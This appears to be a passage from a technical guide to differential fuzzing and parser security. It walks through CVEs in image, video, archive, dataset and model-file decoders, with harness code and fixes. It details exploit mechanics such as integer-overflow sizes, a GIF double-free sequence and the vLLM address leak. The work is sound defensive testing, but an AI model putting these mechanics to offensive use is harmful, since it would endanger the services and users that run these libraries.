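The limit in the last step depends on the format. PNG compression is lossless, so two decoders should produce identical pixels if they use the same settings for colour and transparency. JPEG needs some tolerance because the standard does not require every decoder to produce the same bits, as *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (2019) explains. Decoders may use a faster, less accurate version of the inverse discrete cosine transform, the calculation that turns the stored frequencies back into pixels.

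The average pixel difference makes a poor limit. In a greyscale picture of 10,000 pixels, if rounding changes every pixel by 1, the average difference is 1. If a decoder instead gets every pixel in one 8-by-8 block wrong by 200, the average is 1.28, almost the same. Counting the pixels that differ by more than, say, 20 gives 0 in the first case and 64 in the second. *Inconsistencies in TeX-Produced Documents* (2024) mentions other measures, including comparing histograms, which show how often each brightness occurs. This comparison tolerates small differences but would not detect an upside-down picture.

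The two decoders should also be independent. Pillow and OpenCV both commonly decode JPEGs with libjpeg-turbo, so a bug in that library may affect both outputs in the same way. A decoder with its own code, such as one written in Rust or Go, is a better choice for the comparison.

Comparing more than two implementations makes it easier to tell which one is wrong. *WFDB-x* (2026) describes new versions, in seven programming languages, of a package for medical signal files. The developers compared them with the original C programs on randomly generated recordings. If only some of the new versions differed from the C programs, the error was in the new code. In other cases, all seven agreed with each other but not with the C programs, which revealed integer overflows and reads of uninitialised or freed memory in the C code. Differential fuzzing can therefore find memory errors that change the output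 without causing a crash.

Sorting the reports is the main burden. According to *SmartOracle* (2026), most differences found in a typical campaign are not actionable bugs, and checking them by hand limits how much testers can fuzz. It is best to start with a lossless format and a small set of features that both decoders support. The tester can then add known, harmless differences to the harness as exceptions.

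### Disagreements that change a model's answer

A changed prediction alone does not prove a bug, because two decoders can produce different output without either being faulty. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) found that OpenCV, Pillow and the video library FFmpeg produce different pixel values from the same file, and that a small difference can change a prediction. *SysNoise* (2023) measured a drop in accuracy when a model used one decoder during training and another afterwards.

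Image libraries also resize differently. Pillow averages over a larger area when it shrinks a picture, while some of OpenCV's methods always use the same small number of neighbouring pixels. *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (2026) tested two common image classifiers with both libraries and found that their outputs depended on the resizing method. The experiment did not measure accuracy, and the paper warns that it does not show classifiers to be unusually fragile. Developers can guard against these differences by using the same decoder and resizing method in training and in the deployed service, and by comparing predictions on a fixed set of images before changing either.

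Larger disagreements arise when programs interpret parts of a file differently. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2025) describes video detectors that discard transparency information, so they analyse a different picture from the one a viewer sees. The paper suggests combining each frame with a black background before detection, as standard video players do. In *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch in JPEG files with extra data for high-brightness screens, where the picture a person sees can be entirely different from the one a model processes.

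Differential fuzzing finds such a gap only if one of the two decoders treats the file as the viewer's software does. If both discard the transparency or the brightness data, their output images match and the harness reports nothing. A service that moderates uploads should therefore choose, as the second decoder, the one in its users' browsers or phones.

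## Bugs found in image, video and audio decoders

Media decoders tend to have the same few kinds of bugs. They miscalculate buffer sizes, use numbers from the file without checking them, free memory twice or get stuck in a loop. These bugs are most dangerous in programs that decode files automatically. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Google's Project Zero used CVE-2025-54957, a flaw in the Dolby Digital audio decoder, in an attack on Pixel 10 phones that needed no action from the user. A second flaw, in the driver for the phone's video chip, then gave write access to kernel memory.

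### Size arithmetic

Integer overflows often occur when a decoder calculates how much memory a picture needs. A picture of 32,769 by 32,768 pixels at 4 bytes per pixel needs about 4.3 GB, but in 32-bit unsigned arithmetic the size wraps to 131,072 bytes. One row takes 131,076 bytes, so the decoder runs out of buffer one pixel before the end of the first row.

Small changes in width produce very different fuzzer reports. The table assumes that the harness allows pictures this large and that the file contains enough pixel data to fill the buffer, which is possible even in a small compressed file.

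| Picture | Bytes needed | Bytes allocated | What the fuzzer reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,767 × 32,768 | 4,294,836,224 | 4,294,836,224 | Too much memory |
| 32,768 × 32,768 | 4,294,967,296 | 0 | Heap buffer overflow at the first pixel |
| 32,769 × 32,768 | 4,295,098,368 | 131,072 | Heap buffer overflow at the end of the first row |

AddressSanitizer reports the overflows, and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer's optional check for unsigned overflow reports the multiplication itself. The usual fix is to multiply in 64 bits and compare the result with a limit:

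```c
uint64_t bytes = (uint64_t)width * height * 4;
if (bytes > MAX_IMAGE_BYTES)
    return TOO_LARGE;
```

Xiao and colleagues list an integer overflow in OpenCV, CVE-2017-14136, among the bugs from their study. A newer integer overflow affects Pillow's reader for PSD, the Photoshop format. According to NixOS's security tracker, the overflow is in the handling of tile sizes and could make Pillow write outside a buffer in versions from 10.3.0 up to, but not including, 12.2.0.

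Integer additions can also overflow. BellSoft's *CVE-2026-62292* (2026) describes a bug in libheif, a library for the HEIF and AVIF image formats. The library added an offset and a length to check that a tile lay inside the data. For one very distant tile, the sum wrapped to zero and passed the check, so the program tried to copy a terabyte and crashed.

Programmers can introduce an integer overflow while fixing another bug. BellSoft's *CVE-2026-47251* (2026) describes a check added to libheif to fix an earlier flaw. The check could itself overflow, so a file with a size near the 32-bit maximum bypassed it. The maintainers had closed the issue without testing such a size. Rerunning the original crash file would not have exposed the overflow, so it is worth fuzzing from that file again after a fix.

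### Unchecked header fields

A BMP image can store its colours in a palette, and its header gives the number of entries. OpenCV's BMP reader had room for 256 entries of 4 bytes each, or 1,024 bytes, but copied as many as the header specified. A header that specified 300 entries would make it copy 1,200 bytes, 176 too many. Xiao and colleagues found this bug and used it to take control of a sample image classifier built on Caffe. Rejecting any count above 256 prevents the overflow.

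A fuzzer can easily find this bug if one of its seeds is a BMP with a palette. AFL routinely writes very large integers into files, and almost any large number in this field causes an overflow. But AddressSanitizer may miss the smallest overflows, because the palette is part of a larger decoder object and a slightly excessive count only overwrites the fields next to it. AddressSanitizer reports the error once the copy runs past the end of the whole object.

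OpenCV's `imread` function also accepted the width and height from the file without checking them. Many BMP files store the bottom row first, so `imread` calculated where the last row would begin and started writing there. A malicious header could put that position outside the image's memory. Xiao and colleagues point out that such a write could also change a classification result stored elsewhere in the program.

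The fix added a function that checks an image's size before OpenCV allocates memory for it. The width and height must each be positive and below a maximum. The function also multiplies them in 64 bits and compares the result with the maximum number of pixels. The check covers every format that `imread` supports, including those whose decoders don't check sizes themselves.

### Errors in freeing memory

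Stevens and colleagues used AFL to find two bugs in OpenCV's image code, CVE-2016-1516 and CVE-2016-1517. OpenCV stores a decoded picture in a matrix object, which records where the pixels are in memory. In both bugs, the code overflowed a heap buffer and damaged fields in this object, so the program accessed the wrong memory when it released the matrix. The researchers judged that the first bug could allow code execution through a double free and that the second could crash the program.

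With AddressSanitizer, a fuzzer can report such a bug at the faulty write instead of at the later crash. Stevens and colleagues collected 3,197 images that crashed OpenCV but received only two CVEs for the library. They write that OpenCV's maintainers had acknowledged three vulnerabilities by January 2016, but Xiao and colleagues write that the developers had confirmed none of them.

A simpler example is CVE-2019-11932, a double free in the Android library android-gif-drawable. GCVE's *CVE-2019-11932* (2019) lists versions before 1.2.18 of the library as affected, and versions before 2.19.244 of WhatsApp for Android, which used it. A GIF animation usually has frames of equal size, so the library decodes them all into one buffer. If a frame has a different size, it asks the memory allocator to resize the buffer. This goes wrong with a file like the following:

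1. The first frame is 40 by 10 pixels, so the library allocates 400 bytes.
2. The second frame is 0 by 20 pixels. Resizing a buffer to zero bytes releases it, but the library keeps the old pointer.
3. The third frame also has no pixels, so the library releases the same buffer again.

A researcher known as Awakened found the bug and published it in October 2019. Other apps still included the old library after WhatsApp fixed the bug, according to Trend Micro's *Patched GIF Processing Vuln Still Affects Mobile Apps*.

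IBM later reproduced the bug by fuzzing the library on a phone with AFL++ and Frida, a tool that instruments programs while they run. The library reads a GIF twice, first to collect the size and timing of each frame and then to decode the pixels. Only the second pass can trigger the bug, so the fuzzing harness had to open the file, return to the beginning, decode the frames and release everything.

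IBM calls the bug shallow and easy to reproduce. But its researcher already knew from the published report which function to test, so the experiment doesn't show how long an ordinary campaign would have taken. That time would also depend on the seeds. Zero is one of the first values AFL tries in a size field, but triggering the bug requires a normal frame followed by at least two frames with a zero in that field. If the only seed were a one-frame GIF, the fuzzer would have to construct the other frames itself.

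### Hangs and memory exhaustion

NumPy's `pad()` function adds values around the edges of an array. In 2017 it contained a loop that never ended if the array was empty, because a variable in the loop condition became negative (CVE-2017-12852). Xiao and colleagues created a sound file that triggered this bug and made a sample TensorFlow program for classifying city sounds hang.

A fuzzer reports an infinite loop like this as a timeout. Sanitizers don't detect it because the program performs no illegal operation. The loop is in NumPy rather than the audio decoder, so a harness that tests only the decoder will miss it, but one that tests the whole pipeline can find it. Another of the 15 CVEs, CVE-2017-14144, is a denial of service in the audio module wave.py.

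Circular references often cause hangs. A PDF file's trailers point a parser to the file's contents, and one trailer can refer to another. According to Pillow's release notes, its PDF parser looped forever if a trailer referred to itself or was part of a longer loop (CVE-2026-42310). The parser now keeps a list of the trailers it has processed. The bug resembles the loop of TIFF directories that Herrera and colleagues found by fuzzing from a nearly empty seed.

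A program can run out of memory because it has a size check but doesn't call it everywhere. Pillow normally checks for decompression bombs, but according to NixOS's tracker, the function that combines a font's characters into one bitmap skipped this check before version 12.3.0. A fuzzer with a memory limit can find this bug, but only if its harness converts or saves fonts.

An attacker can use these bugs to stop a service with little effort, though they sound less serious than memory corruption. For example, if a service has eight worker processes and no time limit, eight uploads that each trigger an endless loop will occupy every worker.

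### The vLLM chain

These kinds of bugs continued to appear in 2026. CVE-2026-22778 affects vLLM, a widely used server for running large language models. It combines a leaked memory address with a heap buffer overflow, letting an attacker run commands on the server.

The overflow depends on how video formats store colour. They often split a picture into one plane of brightness values and two planes of colour values. People see fine detail in brightness better than in colour, so each colour plane usually has half the width and height of the brightness plane and needs a quarter of the memory.

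An old version of FFmpeg that came with the OpenCV package had a buffer overflow in its JPEG 2000 decoder. A JPEG 2000 file can include a table that labels its image planes. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026), the decoder followed this table even when it assigned the brightness data to a colour plane's buffer, so three quarters of the data was written past the end of the buffer. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* identifies the overflow as an existing vulnerability, CVE-2025-9951.

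When Pillow cannot identify an image, its error message includes the memory address of the Python object that holds the data, and vLLM sent the full message back to the client. Address randomisation normally leaves an attacker about 4 billion possibilities to guess among, but the leaked address reduced them to about eight, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*.

Only servers running a video model were vulnerable, from version 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1. The attacker sent a link to a video, which the server downloaded and decoded. A default installation did not require a password, and setting an API key did not prevent the attack, because one route processed the video before checking the key.

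A fuzzer with AddressSanitizer could find the overflow, especially if the seeds include a JPEG 2000 file with a channel table. The fuzzer would not report the leak, because the program printed an ordinary error message. A tester could search for such leaks with steered fuzzing, making the harness crash whenever a reply to the client contains what looks like a memory address.

### FFmpeg's MagicYUV decoder

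MagicYUV is a lossless video format for editing. Few people use it, but FFmpeg builds include its decoder by default, so most programs that open videos with FFmpeg can also open MagicYUV files. JFrog's *FFmpeg is vulnerable to a Heap Out-of-Bounds Write in the MagicYUV Decoder* (2026) credits company researcher Ori Hollander with finding CVE-2026-8461.

The bug is a rounding error. MagicYUV divides each picture into horizontal slices and decodes them separately. Suppose a picture has 8 rows, so its half-height colour planes need 4. If the file divides it into slices of 7 rows and 1 row, the decoder rounds up the number of colour rows in each slice and gets 4 for the first and 1 for the second, 5 in total. FFmpeg pads its buffers, so the extra row would still fit in this example, but at other picture sizes it ends up outside the buffer.

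JFrog's *PixelSmash* (2026) reports that a bug in an FFmpeg decoder crashes many media players and servers. JFrog also used a 50-kilobyte video to take control of a Jellyfin media server. *PixelSmash* lists vLLM among the programs that inherited the bug but does not describe an attack on it. FFmpeg 8.1.2 fixes the bug.

OSS-Fuzz had been testing the MagicYUV decoder for at least eight years. Niedermayer (2018), in *avcodec/magicyuv*, fixed a timeout that OSS-Fuzz had found. In February 2020, after OSS-Fuzz found an access outside an array, Niedermayer (2020) added a check for impossible slice heights, but only for interlaced video, which stores odd and even rows separately. OSS-Fuzz later found an out-of-bounds write, which Niedermayer also fixed. An April 2026 copy of Mahol's *MagicYUV decoder* (2016), whose most recent change fixed another OSS-Fuzz report, still applies the slice check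 only to interlaced video. JFrog's suggested patch for people who cannot upgrade applies similar checks to all video.

There are two likely reasons the fuzzer missed this bug. The decoder runs the same code for odd and even slice heights, so an input with an odd height may not count as new. The extra row also often fits in the padding of FFmpeg's buffers, in which case AddressSanitizer doesn't report an error. Slice height would be a good candidate for value coverage because it comes straight from the file and determines where the decoder writes.

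### The libheif findings

iPhones save photographs as HEIC files, a type of HEIF, so many services accept them. libheif, the C++ library that often decodes them, usually arrives as part of another package, such as ImageMagick or the JavaScript library Sharp. Developers may not know they have it.

In July 2026, the security company Hacktron examined Discourse, the software behind OpenAI's public forum. Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI* (2026) explains that Discourse checked most uploaded images with a library called FastImage. FastImage did not support HEIF, so Discourse passed HEIF files to ImageMagick, which used libheif. The researchers asked an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, to inspect the installed copy of libheif, and the model found that it lacked some security fixes, including one for a heap buffer overflow.

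libheif's developers had changed the faulty code the year before, but they had not described the change as a security fix, and it had no CVE. Hacktron suspects that this is why Debian had not added it to the older version in its packages, which Discourse used. The researchers took control of the forum by uploading an image. A separate flaw in OpenAI's login system then gave them access to employees' ChatGPT accounts, and one of those accounts could submit code to OpenAI's private repository. They reported both flaws at once. OpenAI fixed its side the same day, and Discourse released a patch and began to sandbox its image processing.

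The public records do not make clear which bug the researchers used. Hacktron's *Advisories* page connects the Discourse finding with CVE-2026-32882, for which another researcher, Hikai, received the original credit. Debian's *CVE-2026-32882* describes this bug only as a read past a buffer, which could crash the program or leak memory contents. To run code, an attacker normally also needs a way to write to memory.

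The table shows four libheif bugs from 2026, based on records published by OSV and Debian.

| CVE | What goes wrong | Affected versions |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-32740 | When combining tiles of odd height, the decoder writes 64 bytes past a colour plane | Up to 1.21.2 |
| CVE-2026-32741 | The file determines how much data the decoder copies into a mask, even if the mask's buffer is smaller | Up to 1.21.2 |
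| CVE-2026-32882 | The decoder reads the transparency plane using the row length of the colour planes | Up to 1.21.2 |
| CVE-2026-84383 | The decoder allocates one byte per transparency value, then writes two | 1.22.0 to 1.23.1 |

The first bug is very similar to the one in MagicYUV. The last occurs when a file makes the decoder create two transparency planes, one with 8 bits per value and the other with 10 or 12. The program sizes the new buffer for the first plane but also writes the second into it. This bug did not affect version 1.21.2, so users who updated to 1.22.0 for the earlier fixes became vulnerable to it. Version 1.23.2 fixes it.

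Hacktron's *HEIF Heist* reports that the company used libheif bugs to run code on systems at Slack and Meta, and in the web framework Next.js. It also lists GitHub Enterprise Server, but the advisory for that case describes a timing error between simultaneous uploads, not a bug in libheif. The project took three researchers two months and cost less than $3,000 in AI model fees.

libheif has its own fuzz targets, but better fuzzing would not have protected Discourse from a bug that the library's developers had already fixed. Comparing the installed version with the library's recent changes was quicker, and an AI model could do it.

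### The flaws fixed in Pillow 13.0.0

Pillow 13.0.0 came out on October 16, 2026. Its release notes list 17 advisories rated high or critical, according to GitLab (2026). The Hacker News' *Critical Flaw in Python’s Popular Pillow Image Library Allows Code Execution* (2026) describes four of the flaws in detail.

| Flaw | What the program has to do | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow in a JPEG inside a FlashPix file | Open the file, with the optional olefile package installed | Attacker runs a command |
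| CVE-2026-112403 | Make a thumbnail of a lossless JPEG | Crash |
| CVE-2026-112393 | Save a picture to memory as a compressed TIFF | Crash, or code execution with the help of a second flaw |
| CVE-2026-112900 | Open an EPS file whose name the attacker chose | Attacker runs a command |

Pillow already had fuzz harnesses, but a typical one would miss most of these bugs. The example harness shown earlier could reach the FlashPix bug if olefile was installed in the fuzzing environment. It cannot reach the second bug because it never makes a thumbnail. Anthropic found that bug by having Claude study the code, and the security firm Ada Logics confirmed it by hand.

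The third bug is in an encoder and had been there since 2013. A service that converts uploads to TIFF in memory and returns them would run this code on every picture. To test it, a harness has to re-encode the image after loading it.

CVE-2026-112900 is a flaw in how Pillow draws EPS images, not a memory error. EPS is based on PostScript, a language for describing pages, and Pillow runs a separate program, Ghostscript, to draw it. Pillow passed the file's name to Ghostscript without checking it, and Ghostscript could interpret certain names as instructions. A harness that passes data from memory never varies the file name, so it cannot find this bug. Pillow's maintainers rate the bug as moderate because the attacker has to control the file name, but its score in the CVE record is 9.2 out of 10. A service that assigns its own names to uploads is much safer.

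Updating Python packages may not fix every copy of Pillow on a server. Debian 12 and 13 still had no fix for their own Pillow packages on October 26, according to GitLab's *Pillow CVE-2026-112900* (2026).

### Decoders chosen by file content

Image libraries usually ignore the file extension and choose a decoder from the file's first few bytes, so a PNG named photo.jpg still opens. This also means that a service that accepts only names ending in .jpg may still run any decoder its library supports. The FlashPix bug in Pillow is therefore dangerous even though hardly anyone uploads FlashPix files.

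Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai found a more serious bug, CVE-2026-125396, in Ghostscript with the help of AI. PostScript is a full programming language, so Ghostscript runs each PostScript file as a program. A restricted mode is supposed to stop the file from running commands on the computer, but the bug, which was in the font code, allowed a malicious file to switch that mode off. According to iTnews (2026), attackers could give such a file a name ending in .jpg, .png or .pdf. ImageMagick and Pillow still recognised the contents as PostScript and passed the file to Ghostscript.

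pwn.ai confirmed the attack in ten products, including the webmail program Roundcube, where viewing an email with a disguised attachment was enough. Ghostscript's developer, Artifex, fixed the bug in version 10.08.0, released on September 8, 2026. The CVE appeared only in November, so anyone who waited for it before updating remained vulnerable for two months. In 2018, Tavis Ormandy of Google had found a related flaw in the same source file by fuzzing.

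A tester should therefore list all the decoders the library can select, not just the formats the service is meant to accept. Pillow lets a program restrict which formats it tries when opening a file. If the service does this, the harness should use the same list. Otherwise, every available decoder needs its own seeds.

### What OSS-Fuzz found in ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick

ImageMagick and its fork GraphicsMagick each have more than 100 decoders. Gaynor's *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick* describes adding ImageMagick to OSS-Fuzz in December 2017 and GraphicsMagick in February 2018. Many people had already fuzzed and reviewed both, and Hanno Böck, who was experienced in fuzzing, had concluded that no easy bugs remained in ImageMagick. OSS-Fuzz found security issues within hours of each addition, and eventually found more than 425 across the two projects.

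Gaynor attributes much of this to computing power. Each decoder had its own fuzz target, and OSS-Fuzz seemed to give each target about 30 processor cores. A project with 100 decoders would therefore get 3,000 cores, far more than most researchers can afford. Separate targets also ensured that rare formats were fuzzed as much as JPEG.

OSS-Fuzz rebuilds each project daily and keeps fuzzing it indefinitely, so it can catch new bugs soon after they enter the code. It files a report for every crash and checks whether the bug returns after a fix.

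Another advantage was MemorySanitizer, which reports when a program uses memory it has not written to, an error that AddressSanitizer does not detect. If a decoder allocates a picture but fills only half of it, the other half may contain data left over from earlier work. Chris Evans, a security researcher, had shown that an attacker could use such a bug in ImageMagick to obtain secret data. For example, a service that returns thumbnails could leak parts of other users' pictures. Few people use MemorySanitizer on their own because they have to compile every library with it, including the standard C library.

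The 425 issues vary widely in severity, and Gaynor does not say how many of them each factor accounted for. Some old bugs may also count twice because the two programs share much of their history. The result still shows that earlier fuzzing of a library is weak evidence that its decoders are safe, especially if nobody knows which decoders the fuzzer reached.

OSS-Fuzz also reports memory leaks, timeouts and excessive memory use. Researchers looking for vulnerabilities often don't report these, but each one slows or stops the fuzzer. When the maintainers of ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick fixed them, the fuzzer could continue into code it had rarely reached.

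## Bugs found in archives, dataset files and model files

Archives, datasets and model files cause many of the same memory errors as media files. They can also do damage without corrupting memory. For example, an archive entry may overwrite a file elsewhere on the disk, and some model files contain code that runs when a program loads them. AddressSanitizer doesn't report either problem, so the harness needs an extra oracle to detect them.

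### The libarchive bug behind Malheur

Malheur, the malware-clustering program from the steered-fuzzing experiments, reads reports from text files or compressed archives. It unpacks archives with libarchive, a C library that Linux distributions and OS X include. While testing Malheur, Stevens and colleagues found CVE-2016-1541, a heap buffer overflow in libarchive. An attacker who used the overflow to run code inside Malheur could choose any clustering result.

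The researchers describe the bug as a problem with .tar.gz files. However, Wassermann's (2016) *libarchive contains a heap-based buffer overflow due to improper input validation* describes a malicious ZIP file, and the patch changes only libarchive's ZIP reader.

A ZIP file gives a compressed and an uncompressed size for each entry, and the two should be equal if the entry is stored without compression. According to the patch notes, *Fix CVE-2016-1541 (buffer overflow zip_read_mac_metadata)*, libarchive allocated a buffer for Mac file metadata based on the uncompressed size but used the compressed size to limit how much it copied. If a stored entry gave an uncompressed size of 100 bytes and a compressed size of 5,000 bytes, libarchive could write 4,900 bytes past the end of the buffer.

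With the fix, released in version 3.2.0, libarchive rejects an archive if the two sizes of a stored metadata entry differ. It also ignores metadata if either size is above 4 MB, and it never copies more data than fits in the space left in the buffer.

A fuzzer can easily find this bug if its seeds include a ZIP file with uncompressed Mac metadata, because it then only has to raise one size or lower the other to cause an overflow that AddressSanitizer reports. If it started from an ordinary ZIP file, it would have to construct the whole metadata entry itself.

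According to Wassermann's notice, the attacker has to persuade someone to unzip the file. This isn't necessary if a service unpacks uploads automatically, and Malheur's purpose is to process data about files that attackers made.

### Newer libarchive bugs

Mageia's *Updated libarchive packages fix security vulnerabilities* (2026) lists nine CVEs that the Linux distribution fixed in a single update that September. The table shows five of them, along with the earlier CVE-2025-5914.

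| CVE | Input | What goes wrong | What detects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-5914 | RAR | An integer overflow leads to a double free | AddressSanitizer |
| CVE-2026-14164 | RAR5 | libarchive frees a buffer twice through an old pointer | AddressSanitizer |
| CVE-2026-15028 | tar | libarchive reads past a heap buffer while parsing an extended header | AddressSanitizer |
| CVE-2026-5121 | ISO disc image | A heap buffer overflow occurs on 32-bit systems | AddressSanitizer in a 32-bit build |
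| CVE-2026-5745 | Access permissions | libarchive follows a null pointer | Any crash |
| CVE-2026-4111 | RAR5 | Decompression never ends | A time limit |

Sources disagree about how serious the tar bug is. Mageia describes an out-of-bounds read, which usually isn't enough on its own to let an attacker run code, but Ubuntu warns in *USN-8581-1* (2026) that the bug may allow this.

Three of the six bugs are in RAR code, although few datasets come as RAR files. Like image libraries, libarchive can recognise formats by their contents, but it also lets a program enable each format separately. A pipeline that expects only tar and ZIP files should enable only those two.

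The endless loop shows that checksums are not reliable for security. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4111*, the malicious archive passes checksum validation and looks structurally valid, so a program cannot recognise it before unpacking.

Some libarchive bugs depend on how the program is built or used. Ubuntu's *USN-8292-1* limits the ISO overflow to 32-bit systems, so a 64-bit build would not reveal it. A tester whose software also runs on small 32-bit devices should fuzz a 32-bit build too. NVD's *CVE-2025-5914* places the RAR overflow in the function that seeks to a new position in the data, so a harness that only reads each entry from start to finish would probably miss it. Mageia also lists a read past the end of the file that affects piped input (CVE-2025-5918). A harness that supplies the whole file from memory may not reach that bug.

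### Entries that write outside the target folder

Each archive entry has a path. A program that doesn't check this path when extracting the entry can write the file outside the target folder, a bug called path traversal. For example, an entry named `../../app/settings.py` would be written to `app/settings.py` inside the folder two levels above the target folder.

An extractor that rejects names containing `..` can still write files outside the target folder, because an archive can also contain symbolic links, which point to other files or folders. If one entry creates a link to an outside folder and a later entry's path goes through that link, the extractor writes the later file to the outside folder.

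Python's tarfile module has a `filter="data"` option that is meant to block such entries. In June 2025, Python's *Multiple CVEs (1 CRITICAL, 3 HIGH, 1 MODERATE) affecting the tarfile module* disclosed four ways around its extraction filters. The most serious, CVE-2025-4517, let an archive write files anywhere the program had permission to write. The others let an archive create links to locations outside the extraction directory or change the metadata of files there. A fifth bug, CVE-2025-4435, affected programs that set tarfile's error level to 0, which was supposed to make it skip entries that the filter rejected. It extracted them instead.

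Keras's `get_file()` function downloads a dataset and can unpack it with tarfile. It checked the paths itself, then called tarfile without the data filter. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-12638*, the check ran before extraction, but Python failed to correctly resolve links with very long paths during extraction. GitLab's *CVE-2025-12638* (2025) marks this advisory as a duplicate, and the flaw is also numbered CVE-2025-12060.

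Users had to update Keras as well as Python, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12060* (2025). Keras 3.12 fixed the bug but had a related one, described in Rapid7's *CVE-2026-12482*. Keras checked whether ordinary files would stay inside the target folder but did not apply the same check to symbolic links. This second bug matters most on Python 3.10 and 3.11, where Keras relied entirely on its own check.

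None of these bugs corrupts memory, and the program may finish normally, so the harness has to look at the files. A simple version for Atheris could work like this:

```python
def test_one_input(data):
    with tempfile.TemporaryDirectory() as outer:
        target = os.path.join(outer, "target")
        os.mkdir(target)
        try:
            with tarfile.open(fileobj=io.BytesIO(data)) as archive:
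                archive.extractall(target, filter="data")
        except Exception:
            pass                    # rejecting an archive is fine
        if os.listdir(outer) != ["target"]:
            raise RuntimeError("entry outside the target folder")
```

The check runs even if extraction fails, because tarfile may write a file outside the target directory before it reaches a damaged entry. It detects only new files one level above that directory, but the tester can catch writes elsewhere by recording every file the program opens for writing. The harness should run in a disposable container, since an input that triggers the bug may overwrite important files.

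The harness should also report links inside the target that lead outside it. It should resolve them with a different function from the extractor's Python function, because a bug in a shared function could cause both to miss the same link.

The seeds should include archives with symbolic and hard links, and the mutator should repair tar's header checksums. Even then, ordinary mutations of a small archive are unlikely to produce the very long paths that trigger the Keras bug. A generator that varies path length and depth would be more likely to produce them.

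### Decompression bombs

The compression method partly determines how far a decompression bomb can expand. *A better zip bomb* (Fifield, 2019) gives the limit for Deflate as 1,032 to 1, so a 10 MB block of Deflate data can produce at most 10.32 GB.

Other methods have very different ratios. Marie (2016), in *I Came to Drop Bombs*, compressed a 10 GB file of zeros with several tools.

| Tool | Compressed size | Expansion ratio |
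|---|---|---|
| LZ4 | 41.2 MB | 258 to 1 |
| gzip | 10.2 MB | 1,029 to 1 |
| xz | 1.5 MB | 6,875 to 1 |
| bzip2 | 7 KB | About 1.4 million to 1 |

A ZIP file can also exceed Deflate's compression ratio limit if its entries share compressed data. One of Fifield's examples is 42,374 bytes long and has 250 entries that all use the same 21,179-byte block. The block expands to about 21.8 MB, so the archive produces about 5.5 GB, a ratio of 129,000 to 1. A 10 MB version expands to 281 TB, close to the maximum for ZIP files without 64-bit extensions.

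Limiting each entry to 100 MB would not stop the smaller example, because every entry is only about 22 MB. The program has to count the bytes it writes across all entries and stop when the total becomes too large. It should not rely on the sizes in the archive's headers, which may be false.

A fuzzer's memory limit does not reliably detect decompression bombs. If the harness accepts files of up to 200,000 bytes, one layer of Deflate can produce at most 206 MB, far below libFuzzer's default limit of 2 GB. A program that writes its output to disk in small pieces may also use very little memory. The harness should therefore count the output bytes and crash if the total exceeds the service's limit. The decompressor is working correctly in these cases, so this check tests the service's own safeguards.

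### Dataset containers

Large datasets often come in formats that store many arrays or records in one file. A parser for such a format depends on numbers in the file to find the data and allocate memory for it.

| Format | What the file controls | What the parser should check |
|---|---|---|
| HDF5 | Array shapes, positions of data blocks, compression, references to other files | Total size, positions, which files it may open |
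| NumPy's .npy | Number type, array shape, header length | Whether the shape matches the available data |
| TFRecord, used by TensorFlow | Length of each record | Length and checksums, then the contents of the record |
| Parquet | Positions, sizes and encodings of columns | Whether columns lie inside the file and decode to the stated size |
| Arrow | Positions and lengths of memory buffers | Every position before using it |

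Arrow lets programs use data directly from a file's buffers instead of copying it, so a wrong offset in the file may not cause an error until much later, when the program reads a value. A harness should therefore validate the loaded table and read its values after opening the file.

OSS-Fuzz runs the Arrow project's targets for Arrow and Parquet files and also covers the HDF5 library, but it may not test the Python packages built on these libraries. Yegorov and colleagues, for instance, found their HDF5 bug by fuzzing h5py.

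Keras also had a denial-of-service bug in how it loads HDF5 data. A `.keras` model is a ZIP archive that contains JSON settings and an HDF5 file of weights. Corgea's *Keras vulnerable to DoS via Malicious .keras Model* describes a 31 KB model file that declares an array of 50 million by 50 million numbers but stores almost none of them. At 4 bytes per number, the array would need 10 million gigabytes of memory. Keras tried to load the whole array because it never checked the declared shape. NVD's *CVE-2026-0897* lists versions 3.0.0 to 3.13.0 as affected.

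The HDF5 library cannot reject a file just because it declares a large array, since the format allows large arrays that are mostly empty. The program loading the model has to set its own limit on memory use. For a known model, the program can compare the declared shape with the expected one before loading the array.

This bug also shows why a harness should not catch every exception. NumPy raises a memory error immediately if the operating system refuses to allocate 10 million gigabytes. The process may never approach the fuzzer's memory limit, so the fuzzer can miss the bug if the harness ignores the error. With a smaller array, the operating system may grant the request and stop the process later, when memory runs out.

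An HDF5 file can contain a virtual dataset, which combines data from several files into one array. CraftedSignal describes CVE-2026-12480, a bug that could make Keras read other HDF5 files through such a dataset. If a service lets users inspect the loaded model, they might see someone else's data. A fuzzing harness can detect this bug by crashing whenever the loader opens a file other than the one under test.

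Reading a dataset file can lead to code execution without a memory error. PyArrow, the Python version of Arrow, had such a bug in versions 0.14.0 to 14.0.0 (CVE-2023-47248). Arrow and Parquet files could define custom data types in Python's pickle format, and PyArrow loaded those definitions automatically. Loading pickle data can run code, so an untrusted dataset could run code when PyArrow read it. Version 14.0.1 disabled the automatic loading by default. NumPy's .npy files can also contain pickle data, but since version 1.16.3 NumPy loads it only if the program explicitly allows it.

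### GGUF files and llama.cpp

GGUF is the model format of llama.cpp, a C and C++ program that runs language models on the user's own hardware. Many other programs, including Ollama and LM Studio, use llama.cpp's code, so a bug in its GGUF parser can affect people who have never installed llama.cpp directly.

A GGUF file starts with the number of tensors (the arrays that hold the model's weights) and the number of metadata entries. The metadata, a description of each tensor and the weights themselves follow in that order. According to Crucible's *Known CVEs*, a list from a project that fuzzes GGUF parsers, Francesco Benvenuto of Cisco Talos found five vulnerabilities in January 2024, all caused by using a number from the file without checking it.

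| Field | What the parser did wrong | CVE |
|---|---|---|
| Number of metadata entries | Calculated a buffer size that could overflow | CVE-2024-23605 |
| Number of tensors | Calculated a buffer size that could overflow | CVE-2024-21836 |
| Array length | Calculated a buffer size that could overflow | CVE-2024-21825 |
| String length | Added 1 to the length, which could wrap to 0 | CVE-2024-23496 |
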